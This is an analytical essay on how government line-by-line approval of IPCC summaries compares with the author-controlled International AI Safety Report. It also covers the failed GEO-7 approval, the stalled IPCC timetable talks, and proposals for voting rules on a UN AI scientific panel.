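In 2023, India tried and failed to delete the sentence that puts carbon dioxide concentrations at their highest in at least two million years. If an Indian negotiator at the next UN climate talks calls the figure doubtful, any other delegate can reply that India's own government agreed to it. The negotiator must then contradict that government or drop the point, and will usually drop it.

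If every government is in the same position, negotiators can take the figure as given and argue about what to do. This is easier because nearly the same governments belong to the IPCC and to the UN climate treaty. It also helps that the published summary gives little sign of who disputed what, which is why De Pryck calls it a "black box". A negotiator who doubts a sentence will not find a list of governments that doubted it earlier and might lend support.

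No rule makes governments behave this way. The argument relies on embarrassment, so it should work least well on a government that doesn't mind contradicting itself or one that took office after the session. It is also weaker for the many countries that sent one delegate or none to the session, which can say with some justification that they never really agreed.

The evidence that approval wins governments' acceptance comes mostly from people close to the IPCC. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) describes the approved summary as an official view of climate change that is "usually not called into question" in the UN talks. Three of the paper's four authors are helping to write the IPCC's current assessment, and the fourth, Oliver Geden, is a vice-chair of the IPCC's mitigation group. They are well placed to know, but they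 don't report how often anyone has challenged an approved finding.

In their paper, they also imagine a future in which people trust summaries written with AI more than those written by humans, and anyone can use AI to check how far the approved summary departs from the chapters. They expect that negotiators could still use the approved text as before. If they are right, the text's value in the talks comes from governments having agreed to it, so a more accurate summary that no government had approved could not replace it.

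How rarely governments reopen approved findings is a flawed measure of whether approval works. *Intergovernmental Expert Organizations as pre-negotiation sites* (De Pryck and Hughes) points to growing evidence that the most controversial items in approval sessions are those that bear, or might bear, on the climate talks. If delegates argue over these items early and delete whatever they cannot agree on, the findings that reach the talks are the ones nobody much wanted to dispute. Nobody could reopen the country groupings of 2014 as an approved finding, for example, because governments had already removed them. A better test would be whether a government that opposed a sentence and lost, as India did in 2023, disputed it again afterwards.

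De Pryck later observed how the two bodies dealt with each other between 2021 and 2023. *The IPCC and UNFCCC as trading zones* (De Pryck, 2025) calls these exchanges fragile and finds that fitting IPCC findings to the needs of the talks takes significant effort. This is compatible with what Buck and colleagues report. Negotiators can leave a finding unchallenged as a fact and still argue for days over whether it belongs in a decision. De Pryck's earlier chapter notes that negotiators generally find it hard to agree which conclusions matter most to the talks and how to write them into decisions.

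### The quarrel over "welcome"

In 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, which governments had requested. Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections to the report's summary that October, at the approval session in South Korea. Two months later, at the annual UN climate summit in Katowice, Poland, governments had to decide how to acknowledge the report.

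Governments disagreed over whether to "welcome" the report or only "note" it. In UN texts, noting a report records that it exists, while welcoming it expresses a degree of approval. The small island states wanted to welcome it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused. A State Department spokesman said the United States would note the report and thank the scientists, but that welcoming it "would denote endorsement of the report".

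The Saudi negotiator Ayman Shasly blamed the islands. He told Carbon Brief that delegates had already agreed a clean text in the negotiating rooms, that the four countries were ready to adopt it, and that the islands should have objected there instead of in the closing plenary. This is reasonable as a complaint about procedure, and Ben Santer had made much the same complaint about the Saudi delegation in Madrid in 1995.

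The matter remained unresolved until the following June, when delegates met in Bonn. They thanked the IPCC, described the report as the best available science, and closed the item without drawing further conclusions. Down To Earth's *The 50th United Nations Bonn Climate Change Conference didn’t include key findings* takes this to mean that governments did not agree enough on the validity of the science. That goes further than the delegates' text, which praises the science. But the delegates also referred to views on how to "strengthen scientific knowledge" about 1.5 °C, which probably means that some of them had emphasized the gaps in it.

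In Katowice, the four countries could reduce the report's influence without disputing any approved sentence, by keeping governments from jointly welcoming it. According to the ownership argument, a government will not deny what it has agreed to, but it can accept a sentence and still prevent it from having consequences.

The American case is worse for the argument that approval wins acceptance. When the United States approved the text in October, it put on record that approval did not amount to endorsement. In December the State Department repeated that the country had "not endorsed the findings". A government that withholds endorsement when it approves a text can later distance itself from the findings with little embarrassment.

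Approval may bind governments more firmly in court than in the talks. De Pryck observes that civil society groups have begun to use the summaries' political status by offering them as legal evidence in climate lawsuits. A government being sued cannot settle the case by negotiating over wording, and its opponents can point out that it approved the text.

### Ownership at the expense of relevance

De Pryck also doubts that ownership is always worth having, because authors and delegates who want everyone's agreement may produce a text that is less useful to its intended readers.

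Participants in an approval session seek consensus in two ways. They look for conclusions that everybody shares, which tends to remove contested ones. They also try to include every party's concerns, so a sharp statement ends up among others that balance it. Delegates are also more comfortable with wording that does not name particular actors or sectors. The resulting summary can describe the planet well but be hard to apply to one country, and it can avoid the questions that divide governments. De Pryck thinks such summaries may help preserve the status quo and make the climate talks more rigid.

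The UK government's *IPCC AR7 idea generation workshop* says that users have expressed a need for more "actionable" IPCC reports, meaning reports that are more helpful to someone working out how to act. In September 2023 about 170 policymakers, practitioners and IPCC authors from 62 countries met at the Royal Society in London to discuss how to meet this need in the next reports. Approval is unlikely to be the only reason the reports are not more actionable. Any global assessment would struggle to advise a particular coastal town, and De Pryck notes the suggestion that governments contribute to the abstract, global framing "as much as scientists" do.

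Approval also makes summaries more relevant in some respects, as De Pryck agrees. Mach and colleagues found that revisions made to the 2014 impacts summary during the approval session served policy relevance more often than earlier revisions did. Delegates presumably add useful detail where they have little at stake and remove it where they have a lot. If so, the detail lost is mostly on subjects that governments are negotiating, where an agreed set of facts would have been most useful.

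De Pryck (2023), in *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*, mentions two remedies that other researchers have proposed: giving more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, and taking the most controversial political questions to separate bodies that are independent of governments. Both would give up some ownership to gain relevance. De Pryck argues that the IPCC itself must accept its political role or become obsolete.

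### What members of parliament know

The delegates who agree to a summary are usually officials, such as staff from a weather service or a foreign ministry. When Rajendra Pachauri told heads of government that they had "full ownership" of the IPCC's findings, a few of their staff had made that commitment for them. Most of the members of parliament who vote on climate laws had never seen the draft. A country can therefore accept a finding that many of its politicians do not know about.

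Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, tested knowledge of one finding from the IPCC's 2022 mitigation report, that global emissions must peak by 2025 for the world to have a chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. News outlets from the Guardian to the Daily Mail had covered the finding. The UK was also a promising place to look for people who knew it, because the country had an early climate law and had recently hosted a climate summit.

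In September and October 2023, the polling company Savanta asked 100 members of the House of Commons by what date emissions must peak, according to one of the IPCC's 2022 reports. Savanta explained in a sentence what the IPCC was and asked the members to choose among six dates, guessing if they were unsure. It weighted the answers to match the make-up of the House.

| Date chosen | Share of MPs |
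|---|---|
| 2025 (correct) | 14.9% |
| 2030 | 30.8% |
| 2035 | 23.3% |
| 2040 | 11.7% |
| 2045 | 3.0% |
| 2050 | 16.3% |

Picking at random among six dates would give the right answer about 17% of the time, so the MPs did no better than chance. Kenny and Geese suspect that those who chose 2050 were thinking of the UK's net zero emissions target. About 27% of Labour MPs and 8.5% of Conservative MPs answered correctly, but the sample was so small that this amounts to roughly nine people and four. Just under 15% of the British public got it right, the same as the MPs, compared with only 10% of the German public.

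The survey covers one finding in one parliament, and its sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Savanta did not invite ministers because they are not allowed to express views that differ from government policy, but they are the MPs officials would have been most likely to brief on the report. An MP could also not know the date and still know that emissions have to fall quickly. Kenny and Geese cite a BBC headline as evidence that the media treated the date as a "key finding", but the full headline is "Climate change: key UN finding widely misinterpreted". Some MPs may therefore have followed the news and still misunderstood the finding.

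Even so, the result suggests that approval and heavy press coverage are not enough to make legislators familiar with a finding. The UK does not seem unusual in this. Kenny and Geese mention a 2010 survey in which legislators in Peru knew little about ten statements based on the IPCC's 2007 report.

We cannot tell from the survey whether approval helped. Testing that would require asking the same MPs about an equally prominent finding that no government had approved. If only 5% knew that finding, the 15% who knew the approved one would be some evidence that approval helped. The ownership argument also does not depend on MPs knowing the finding. British negotiators can hold other countries to an approved sentence even if hardly any MPs could recall it.

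### How governments have received the AI report

No government has approved any of the text of the International AI Safety Report, so its reception is a rough test of whether governments will use findings they never agreed to.

Governments received the report well at first. The interim edition came out in May 2024, the same month as an AI summit in Seoul. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders representing the European Union and ten countries, including the United States, said they intended to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued the next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative noted the interim edition's publication,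 resolved to work together on future reports, and looked forward to the final version.

In 2018, the United States had been willing to "note" the 1.5 °C report but not to welcome it. The author-controlled AI report thus received about the same recognition from Washington as a report whose summary American delegates had approved. Saudi Arabia, which had also refused to welcome the climate report, was among the countries that noted the AI report. This comparison slightly overstates the AI report's acceptance, because the Seoul texts were not UN decisions, neither China nor Russia joined them, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves a government free to do nothing.

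The report received less attention at later summits. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, as the ministers in Seoul had hoped. But that summit's statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) does not mention the report, though it does reaffirm the participants' commitment to set up the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The second edition came out in February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in New Delhi. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a foreword that the report would be "showcased" there. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which ninety countries endorsed, takes note of a charter, two playbooks and several voluntary platforms, but does not mention the report.

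The omission does not mean that governments rejected the report's findings. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the host country's technology minister, wrote a foreword for the same edition of Bengio and colleagues' report and repeated one of its less comfortable conclusions, that risk management frameworks are "still immature" and the evidence has significant gaps. The declaration that India then negotiated with the other governments contains nothing so direct. It recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and the importance of understanding AI's "potential security aspects". It is evidently easier for one minister to accept a finding in a signed foreword than for ninety governments to include it in a joint text.

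It is unclear whether an approved summary would have fared better at the Paris or New Delhi summits. Governments would have had a text that their own delegates had agreed to, and someone at the summit could have cited it. But the hosts of both summits had other priorities, and Katowice shows that approval does not guarantee a report a favorable mention.

### The missing American name

The United States supported the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number of countries that nominated panel members as 29. The number had been 30 before the United States left. Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version.

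"Signing" here means agreeing to be listed among the nominating countries, since the report needs no signatures. The United States gave no public reason for withholding its name, and the Commerce Department, whose lawyer had sat on the panel, did not respond to a request for comment.

The United States may have disliked the report's content, or it may have been withdrawing from international arrangements in general, as it did from the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. General withdrawal is probably not the whole explanation, since the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration that February. The declaration says little about the dangers of AI and describes most of its initiatives as voluntary, so a government that objected to the report's focus on risk could have accepted it more easily, but this is still guesswork.

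Under the panel's rules, an American member could instead have asked for a printed dissent, as the Irish member did in 2024, and readers would then have known which findings the United States disputed and why. At the IPCC in 2018, the United States at least left a statement in the record. Under author control, a government's refusal does little harm to the report, but the government can also leave without explaining itself, and the authors cannot answer objections it has not stated.

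The refusal did not delay publication, and the remaining countries included China and Saudi Arabia. But panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, so the report lost an official advocate in the country where many of the leading AI companies are based. Several of those companies still reviewed the draft, and many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities. The main loss is probably standing, because an American official who wants to dismiss the report can now say that the government did not support it.

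Under line-by-line approval, a government that attends and refuses to agree can do far more damage than one that stays away, because an absent government has no veto. The collapse of a UN environment summary in 2025 showed this danger. The United States did not attend an IPCC meeting in China in early 2025, its first absence in the panel's history, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. The other governments met without it. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had received no formal word from Washington and said the panel would have to think "more seriously" about how to manage a possible withdrawal.

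Within about a year, the United States missed a meeting of the IPCC, which gives it a veto over summaries, and withdrew its name from the AI report, which does not. It had approved IPCC summaries for decades, but that did not ensure it kept taking part. The change of administration in Washington seems to have mattered more than either procedure.

### What governments have done with the AI report

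Governments have documented only modest use of the findings. The leaders in Seoul promised to let such reports guide their policies, but that is only a first step. India's minister drew on the findings in public. Australia has done a little more to spread them. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page introduces the new edition and names the Australian panel member and the local organisations that contributed. Its page for the 2025 edition reduces that report to three questions: what AI can do, what the risks are and what can reduce them. It gives examples such as scams and help with hacking.

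All this amounts to distribution and goodwill, and none of it is a law, a budget or a regulator's decision based on a finding in the report. Officials may well have used the report in private briefings, which leave no public trace. Researchers have had the same difficulty tracing how governments use IPCC reports, even in countries friendly to the IPCC.

The two reports differ in more than government approval, so approval may not explain a difference in their uptake. The IPCC is decades old and serves a treaty whose parties request its reports, while the AI report has had only two full editions and has no treaty behind it. If ministers cite the IPCC more often, the reason may be that it is older, better known or more useful to them, rather than that their delegates agreed its wording.

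Governments also take part in both reports before the text is final. De Pryck argues that their sense of ownership grows throughout the process, from the outline and written comments to the approval session. The governments behind the AI report nominate advisers who comment on drafts, so they may already feel some of the ownership attributed to approval. A fair comparison would have to isolate what the approval session adds.

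The IPCC's documents offer a closer comparison, because governments approve the summary but not the technical summary or the chapters. Researchers could track which findings appear in national policy papers. But the approved findings are also the shortest and most heavily promoted, which would make them more likely to appear regardless of approval. Delegates can also take up unapproved material, as they did in Bali in 2007 with a figure on emission cuts.

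An experiment could remove some of these problems. Officials in several countries would read the same finding. Half would be told that governments had approved it line by line, and half that independent scientists had the final say. They would then say whether they would put it in a briefing for their minister or rely on it in a negotiation. This would measure the effect of being told who had the final say, but not whatever delegates gain from a week of arguing with the authors, which might matter more.

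Even a clear result for climate change might not carry over to AI. The ownership argument is mainly about treaty talks, where a delegate who disputes an approved sentence faces other governments that agreed to it. Governments have no comparable negotiations on AI. Their summit statements are voluntary and each host starts a new text, so a government can usually leave out an awkward finding without denying it.

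## What happens when governments cannot agree?

Approval by consensus can also leave a report with no summary. This happened in 2025 to the seventh edition of the Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7), the flagship report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). GEO-7 covers climate change, biodiversity loss, land degradation, and pollution and waste. In total, 287 scientists from 82 countries worked on it, according to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, which relays reporting by The New York Times.

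### How the environment report lost its summary

UNEP planned an approval process much like the IPCC's. According to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*, authors would draft the summary for policymakers in South Korea in June 2025, governments would review it from August to October, and delegates would approve it in October for a December launch.

The delegates met for five days in late October and could not agree. Minutes seen by AFP show that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels (Taipei Times, 2025). Other countries objected to other passages. According to e-mc2.gr, Russia and Iran also opposed the conclusions.

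Robert Watson, one of the report's four co-chairs, told the BBC that the United States did not attend the meeting in Nairobi, joined by teleconference "at the very end", and said it could not agree with most of the report. Watson understood this to mean everything on climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies, which is too broad an objection for a chair to send to a huddle.

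*EXPOSED*, a page from the advocacy group Power Shift Africa, reproduces Watson's remarks and accuses the United States of hijacking the report. That may exaggerate the American role, since Saudi opposition to the fossil fuel passages could have prevented consensus on its own. But Saudi delegates at the IPCC have often settled for softer wording, so the other governments might have reached a deal if the Americans had stayed away.

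In Nairobi, the scientists would not change their findings. In 2014, IPCC scientists had let governments delete figures from the mitigation summary, which was still approved. It is unclear whether similar cuts would have been enough to reach agreement in Nairobi.

UNEP launched the report on 9 December 2025 with an executive summary instead of a summary for policymakers. The acknowledgements in the executive summary (UNEP, *Global Environment Outlook 7*, 2025) credit the co-chairs and all the authors and fellows whose work on the main report it draws on, but do not identify who drafted it. A disclaimer attributes the views to the authors and adds that UNEP may not share them. Only about six weeks passed between the meeting and the launch, so the executive summary probably reuses much of the draft that governments had failed to approve.

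Governments would have struggled to agree on some of its sentences in an approval session. It attributes the growth in resource consumption primarily to resource-intensive lifestyles, "especially in high-income countries", along with economic growth, population change and urbanisation. It calls for phasing out and repurposing about $1.5 trillion a year in environmentally harmful subsidies, and for reforming "vested interests", a phrase that appeared in a leaked draft of an IPCC summary but not in the final version.

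These sentences are blunt, but several are recommendations, which the IPCC and the AI report both try to avoid. A government can accept all the evidence on fossil fuels and still object to a summary that recommends phasing them out. GEO-7 is therefore an imperfect test of how governments treat unwelcome science, because it also gave them policies to reject.

Henri Rueff, a coordinating lead author, considered the outcome a serious setback. He told Allheilig in *We need stronger international cooperation, not less* that the consensus rule had let a few delegations block progress with "procedural rather than evidential objections". AFP's account of the minutes suggests that these delegations also objected to the content. Rueff also said that findings carry less weight without governments' endorsement, and that scientific rigour should not be subject to political negotiation. It is hard to have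 both if governments will endorse only a text they have negotiated. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called the missing summary "regrettable" but thought the report's integrity was beyond question.

UNEP then launched GEO-7 at the UN Environment Assembly. Governments there could not agree on how to mention it in a decision on UNEP's strategy for 2026 to 2029, so they left it out of the decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). But the ministers' declaration welcomed the report's launch. In Katowice in 2018, four governments had refused to "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved. Welcoming a launch commits a government to less than welcoming a report, but GEO-7 did not obviously fare worse for lacking an approved summary.

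### Three years without a timetable

The IPCC has not lost a summary in this way, but since January 2024 its member governments have failed to agree on when to publish the three main volumes of its seventh assessment. Nobody in this dispute is asking to change a finding. However, governments set the schedule by consensus, just as they approve a summary, so a minority can block either one.

Governments agreed the schedules for the fifth and sixth IPCC assessments "with little difficulty", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025). The seventh is different because of the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The second stocktake ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and least developed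 countries want all three volumes of the assessment out by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those that want more time.

When governments met in Lima in October 2025, the IPCC's leaders proposed approval sessions in May, June and July 2028. After objections, they moved the June session to July and the July session to September, and lengthened the review periods. Most governments supported the new schedule, and Grenada called it a "compromise of a compromise". A smaller but growing group still opposed it. Kenya argued that a slower schedule would be a "great equaliser" for authors and agencies in developing countries, and India considered the stocktake "extraneous" to the IPCC's work.

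The IPCC's survey found that governments with few staff struggle to review long drafts, but many of the countries with the fewest staff want the faster schedule. Lindsey Fielder Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, told Carbon Brief that the opponents had "serious and genuine concerns" about fairness. She also suspected that they used complaints about timing and capacity to hide other motives. Lisa Schipper, who helped write the sixth assessment, called the refusal to set a deadline a tactic for playing down climate science.

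The panel's chair, Jim Skea, left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the next meeting, in Bangkok in March 2026, because he saw no sign that governments would compromise. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records that Saudi Arabia, India, China and others insisted on discussing the timetable, and that delegates spent much of the first day arguing over the agenda before they added it. By then, some governments had stayed at home or sent delegates with no mandate to negotiate on it, and the talks made no progress.

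In October 2026 governments tried again in Addis Ababa. Skea had warned that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options delegates were still considering when time ran out.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
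| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver every volume before the 2028 summit. But under all four options, only the first volume would be out by June 2028, when the technical phase of the stocktake ends. Experts and governments go through the evidence in that phase, so the faster schedules would help the stocktake less than one might expect from the argument over them.

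Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reports that Skea suspended the session and called it a "profound disappointment". Governments had also failed to agree on a budget, partly because some thought certain budget proposals favoured a particular timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC's staff could not have spent existing funds on meetings or daily work.

The session resumed online in December. Governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", and put off talks on the timetable until their March 2027 meeting in Singapore. The IPCC said in a press release that work on all its planned reports could continue. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical-science group, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue "under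 very difficult conditions".

Many governments were absent from the resumed session. More than 30 African countries had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief for its *Q&A* (2026) that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

If Skea was right about the deadline, the governments that wanted a slower schedule have largely got one without persuading anybody, because each failed meeting made the 2028 dates harder to keep. Decision by consensus tends to favour the governments that mind delay least. But it would be unfair to say that India and Saudi Arabia only stalled, since both had pressed for talks on the timetable in Bangkok, where Saudi Arabia warned that waiting could hold up the budget.

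### A review of the rules

In Bangkok, governments were also supposed to review the IPCC's principles and procedures, as they must at least every five years. The twelve topics picked by the panel's elected leadership included author selection, conflicts of interest, copyright and the use of AI, but not line-by-line approval.

Many governments thought the rules worked well and wanted a short review that would end by October. India and Saudi Arabia wanted a review with no time limit. Saudi Arabia asked the panel to clarify the role of government review and to require consensus for every decision, including procedural ones. The Netherlands opposed any wider use of consensus because it could make decisions harder to reach.

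A draft decision described the existing rules as robust and said they had worked well. Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya objected even to this wording. Governments finally adopted a text that notes "the diversity of views" and leaves the review to future sessions. Governments that value their power over summaries could likewise refuse to agree to any limit on it.

Delegates in Bangkok could not even approve the minutes of their three previous meetings. Germany and France wanted the minutes to show which countries had said what. Saudi Arabia opposed any count of how many speakers had supported a position. India argued that such numbers do not matter in a body that works by consensus. India was right about the rule, which helps explain why a large majority for the faster timetable achieved so little.

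### What approval costs in time

The 2022 mitigation summary took 18 weeks from the start of the final government review to formal approval. Comments took nine weeks, redrafting seven and the approval session two. Delegates worked through the 43-page draft at about three pages a day.

Approval takes up a small part of the IPCC's assessment cycle. A cycle of six and a half years, the length proposed for the current one, has about 340 weeks, and 18 weeks is roughly 5% of that. If the three volumes and the synthesis report each needed 18 weeks for approval, with no overlap with other work, approval would take up about a fifth of the cycle. In practice, writing can continue on one volume while governments review another.

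Drafting and review take far longer than approval sessions. The IPCC selected authors for its seventh assessment in August 2025, and even under the earliest option from Addis Ababa, the first volume would come out in April 2028, 32 months later. In between, experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and governments review a third. If the IPCC abolished approval sessions but kept these reviews, each volume would appear about two weeks sooner. If it also dropped the last government review and the redrafting, it would save about four of the 32 months.

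The same 18 weeks would take up about a third of a yearly AI report's cycle, leaving 34 weeks for planning, writing and expert review. To publish in early February 2026, the International AI Safety Report would have had to send governments a draft around the start of October 2025, before either of that autumn's Key Updates came out. Its writers could have added newer evidence while redrafting, but delegates would then have seen it shortly before they had to agree to it.

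Approval would probably add less than a third of a year, though. The AI report's panel already comments on drafts, so some of those weeks are already spent on government comments. The report's executive summary is also much shorter than the IPCC's. At three pages a day, delegates would need three or four days for the ten pages of the 2025 edition and one day for the three pages of the 2026 edition. If governments had four weeks to comment, the writers had two to redraft, and the session lasted one, approval would take seven weeks, or about an eighth of the year.

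Short texts may be harder to negotiate, page for page, than long ones, because nearly every sentence in a three-page summary states a main finding. Governments would also have to find staff for this work every year. In Bangkok, India asked that governments never have to do one review straight after another, and several developing countries already consider three IPCC reviews in one year too many.

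A failed session would cause a delay much longer than seven weeks. A report that comes out every six years can wait a few months for a second attempt at approval, but by then a yearly report would be close to its next edition. In *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, Varadhan (2026) points out that the IPCC's impasse over its timetable had lasted nearly three years by October 2026. In that time, the AI report had an interim edition, two full editions and two Key Updates. The comparison is unfair to the IPCC, whose report is a much larger undertaking and whose authors kept working throughout, although they did not know when their work was due.

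### A missing summary or an ignored one

The United States objected to reports under both procedures. In October 2025 it rejected most of GEO-7, which gave governments a veto, and the report ended up without a summary for policymakers. By February 2026 it had withheld its name from the AI report, but governments could not veto that report and it was published anyway. A veto lets one government deny all the others an agreed summary, while under author control a government that objects can withdraw only its own support.

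Author control therefore always produces a text, but governments may do nothing with it. The summit statements from Paris and New Delhi did not mention the AI report. GEO-7 was in a similar position after approval failed, with a summary by its authors that governments could use or ignore. It may be worse off than a report that never sought approval, because critics can point out that governments were asked to agree and did not. Nobody has asked governments to agree to the AI report.

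The outcome in Nairobi also suited the governments that objected. If Saudi Arabia had accepted a compromise on fossil fuels, other delegates could have quoted it in later negotiations as something the Saudis had agreed to. The executive summary is blunter than a compromise would have been, but governments did not approve it, so it binds none of them. At the IPCC, authors have sometimes won concessions by threatening to walk out, but that threat only works on governments that want a summary.

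## What lies between the two models, and where does the UN's AI panel stand?

Governments can have a say in a summary without each holding a veto. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a council of governments that would vote on changes to a UN report. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed that governments negotiate one AI report while scientists publish another on their own. Under the ozone treaty, governments leave the summary to its authors and argue afterwards about what to do.

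| Design | Who can change a sentence | Who can stop the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | All governments together, by consensus | Governments that refuse consensus |
| Oxford proposal (Morse and colleagues) | 27 of 40 governments on a council | 14 of the 40 |
| Carnegie and Oxford plan (Pouget and colleagues), UN report | Governments and scientists, much as at the IPCC | Governments that refuse consensus |
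| Carnegie and Oxford plan, scientists' report | Its authors | No government |
| Ozone assessments | Their authors | No government |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | No government |

### A council that votes on amendments

In the spring of 2025, while governments were still negotiating the design of the UN's AI panel, Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms. Each region might get three or four reserved seats, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have a place. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts, none currently employed by a government or a company, would write the annual report.

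The experts' text would stand unless two thirds of the council (27 governments) voted to amend it. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, which Morse and colleagues liken to the reservation a state can attach to one paragraph of a treaty. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds vote if not.

The amendment rule protects the authors well. The final vote is more dangerous for them, because 14 governments can deny the report its two-thirds majority and could demand changes in exchange for their support. Those changes would still need 13 more votes to pass, but other governments might provide those votes to save the report.

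Voting would also commit fewer governments to a summary than consensus does. A government that accepts a sentence at the IPCC has a hard time disputing it later, but one that lost a vote could say it never agreed and point to its footnote. The 153 UN members without a council seat could also say they never agreed. Morse and colleagues expect the support of member states to bring a report more publicity and more influence on policy. That is plausible, but a majority vote would provide less of that support. However, voting would stop a few governments from blocking a summary, as they did in Nairobi in 2025.

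Morse and colleagues cite two precedents, the International Civil Aviation Organization's 36-state council and the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board, which approves updates to safety standards. Both show that a small council of states can deal with technical material. They are less useful as precedents for approving scientific findings, because a safety standard is a choice that a majority can settle, while a vote of 27 to 13 does not make a claim about AI more likely to be true.

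The plan also includes reports that governments would never vote on. Four working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for development. Each group would report every six months and publish a preliminary version as soon as the group itself had approved it. The expert committee would then build the annual report from these reports.

Readers could therefore compare what the council approved with the report the experts had already published, and see any findings that governments had removed. The IPCC's chapters allow a similar comparison, but they run to thousands of pages, and authors adjust them to match the approved summary.

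### What a veto does to one sentence

A small calculation shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose each of the IPCC's 195 member governments independently has a 0.5% chance of vetoing a given sentence. The sentence survives unchanged only if none of them vetoes it, and the chance of that is 0.995 to the power 195, or about 38%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real chance of a veto.

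Under a two-thirds rule, by contrast, 27 of the 40 governments on the Oxford council would have to object to the same sentence. If each had a 0.5% chance of objecting, this would practically never happen. Even if each had a 50% chance, 27 or more would object only about 2% of the time.

The next table shows how often a sentence survives when any one government can veto it. The middle row uses 111 governments, the average attendance Hughes found at the IPCC's sessions on synthesis reports.

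| Governments with a veto | Each objects 0.1% of the time | Each objects 0.5% of the time | Each objects 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 82% | 38% | 2% |
| 111 | 89% | 57% | 11% |
| 40 | 96% | 82% | 45% |

With 195 governments, a small rise in each one's chance of objecting to a given sentence, from 0.5% to 2%, would leave almost no sentence untouched. An approval process could therefore work for years and then stall as the subject became more political, even if the rules stayed the same.

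The model leaves out most of what happens in an approval session. Delegates usually reword a disputed sentence instead of deleting it, and sometimes they improve it, as China did in 2022 when it pointed out that records of emissions did not cover all of human history. Governments also trade concessions, and a lone objector often gives way. But authors may also soften a sentence in advance because they expect a veto, and the model would count that sentence as having survived.

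Sentences also differ in how many objections they draw. One about rainfall may draw none, while one about which countries caused past emissions may draw thirty. If so, far more than 38% of the text could survive, but the losses would fall on the findings governments care about most.

The least realistic part is the assumption that governments act independently. If they act in blocs, a sentence is more likely to survive a veto rule. With the 195 governments in 20 blocs, each with a 0.5% chance of objecting, it would survive about 90% of the time. But blocs also make amendments possible under a two-thirds rule. The bloc of 134 developing countries for which Tony Oweke negotiated makes up 69% of the UN's 193 members. With a proportional share of the Oxford council, it would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it needed to rewrite any sentence.

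The bloc would probably not vote as one on most findings, since its members include oil exporters, small island states and several countries with large AI industries. It might on unequal access to AI, where its members have more in common. A two-thirds rule protects authors from a few determined governments but not from a large majority.

### Two reports with different masters

Trager was also a core contributor to the 2024 paper by Pouget and colleagues. In their plan, the UN's negotiated report would come out every few years and cover benefits as well as risks, because many countries, including China and France, worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about its dangers. A separate body would publish the scientists' report every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI.

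Pouget and colleagues thought a single report would face irreconcilable demands. A broad scope would attract more governments but also give them more to disagree about. Strict reliance on peer-reviewed research would make it more rigorous but would exclude much of the newest evidence, some of which belongs to companies. They considered three hosts for the scientists' report and found drawbacks in each: the network of government AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council had weaker funding.

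With two reports, a government could not suppress a finding by blocking it in the negotiated one. But the reports would overlap on AI's risks and might describe the same danger in different words. A government could then quote the milder version and say that only that version had official approval. Pouget and colleagues want the two bodies to share advisers and attend each other's meetings, which might help them catch accidental contradictions. They also warn that too close a connection could slow the scientists down or compromise them.

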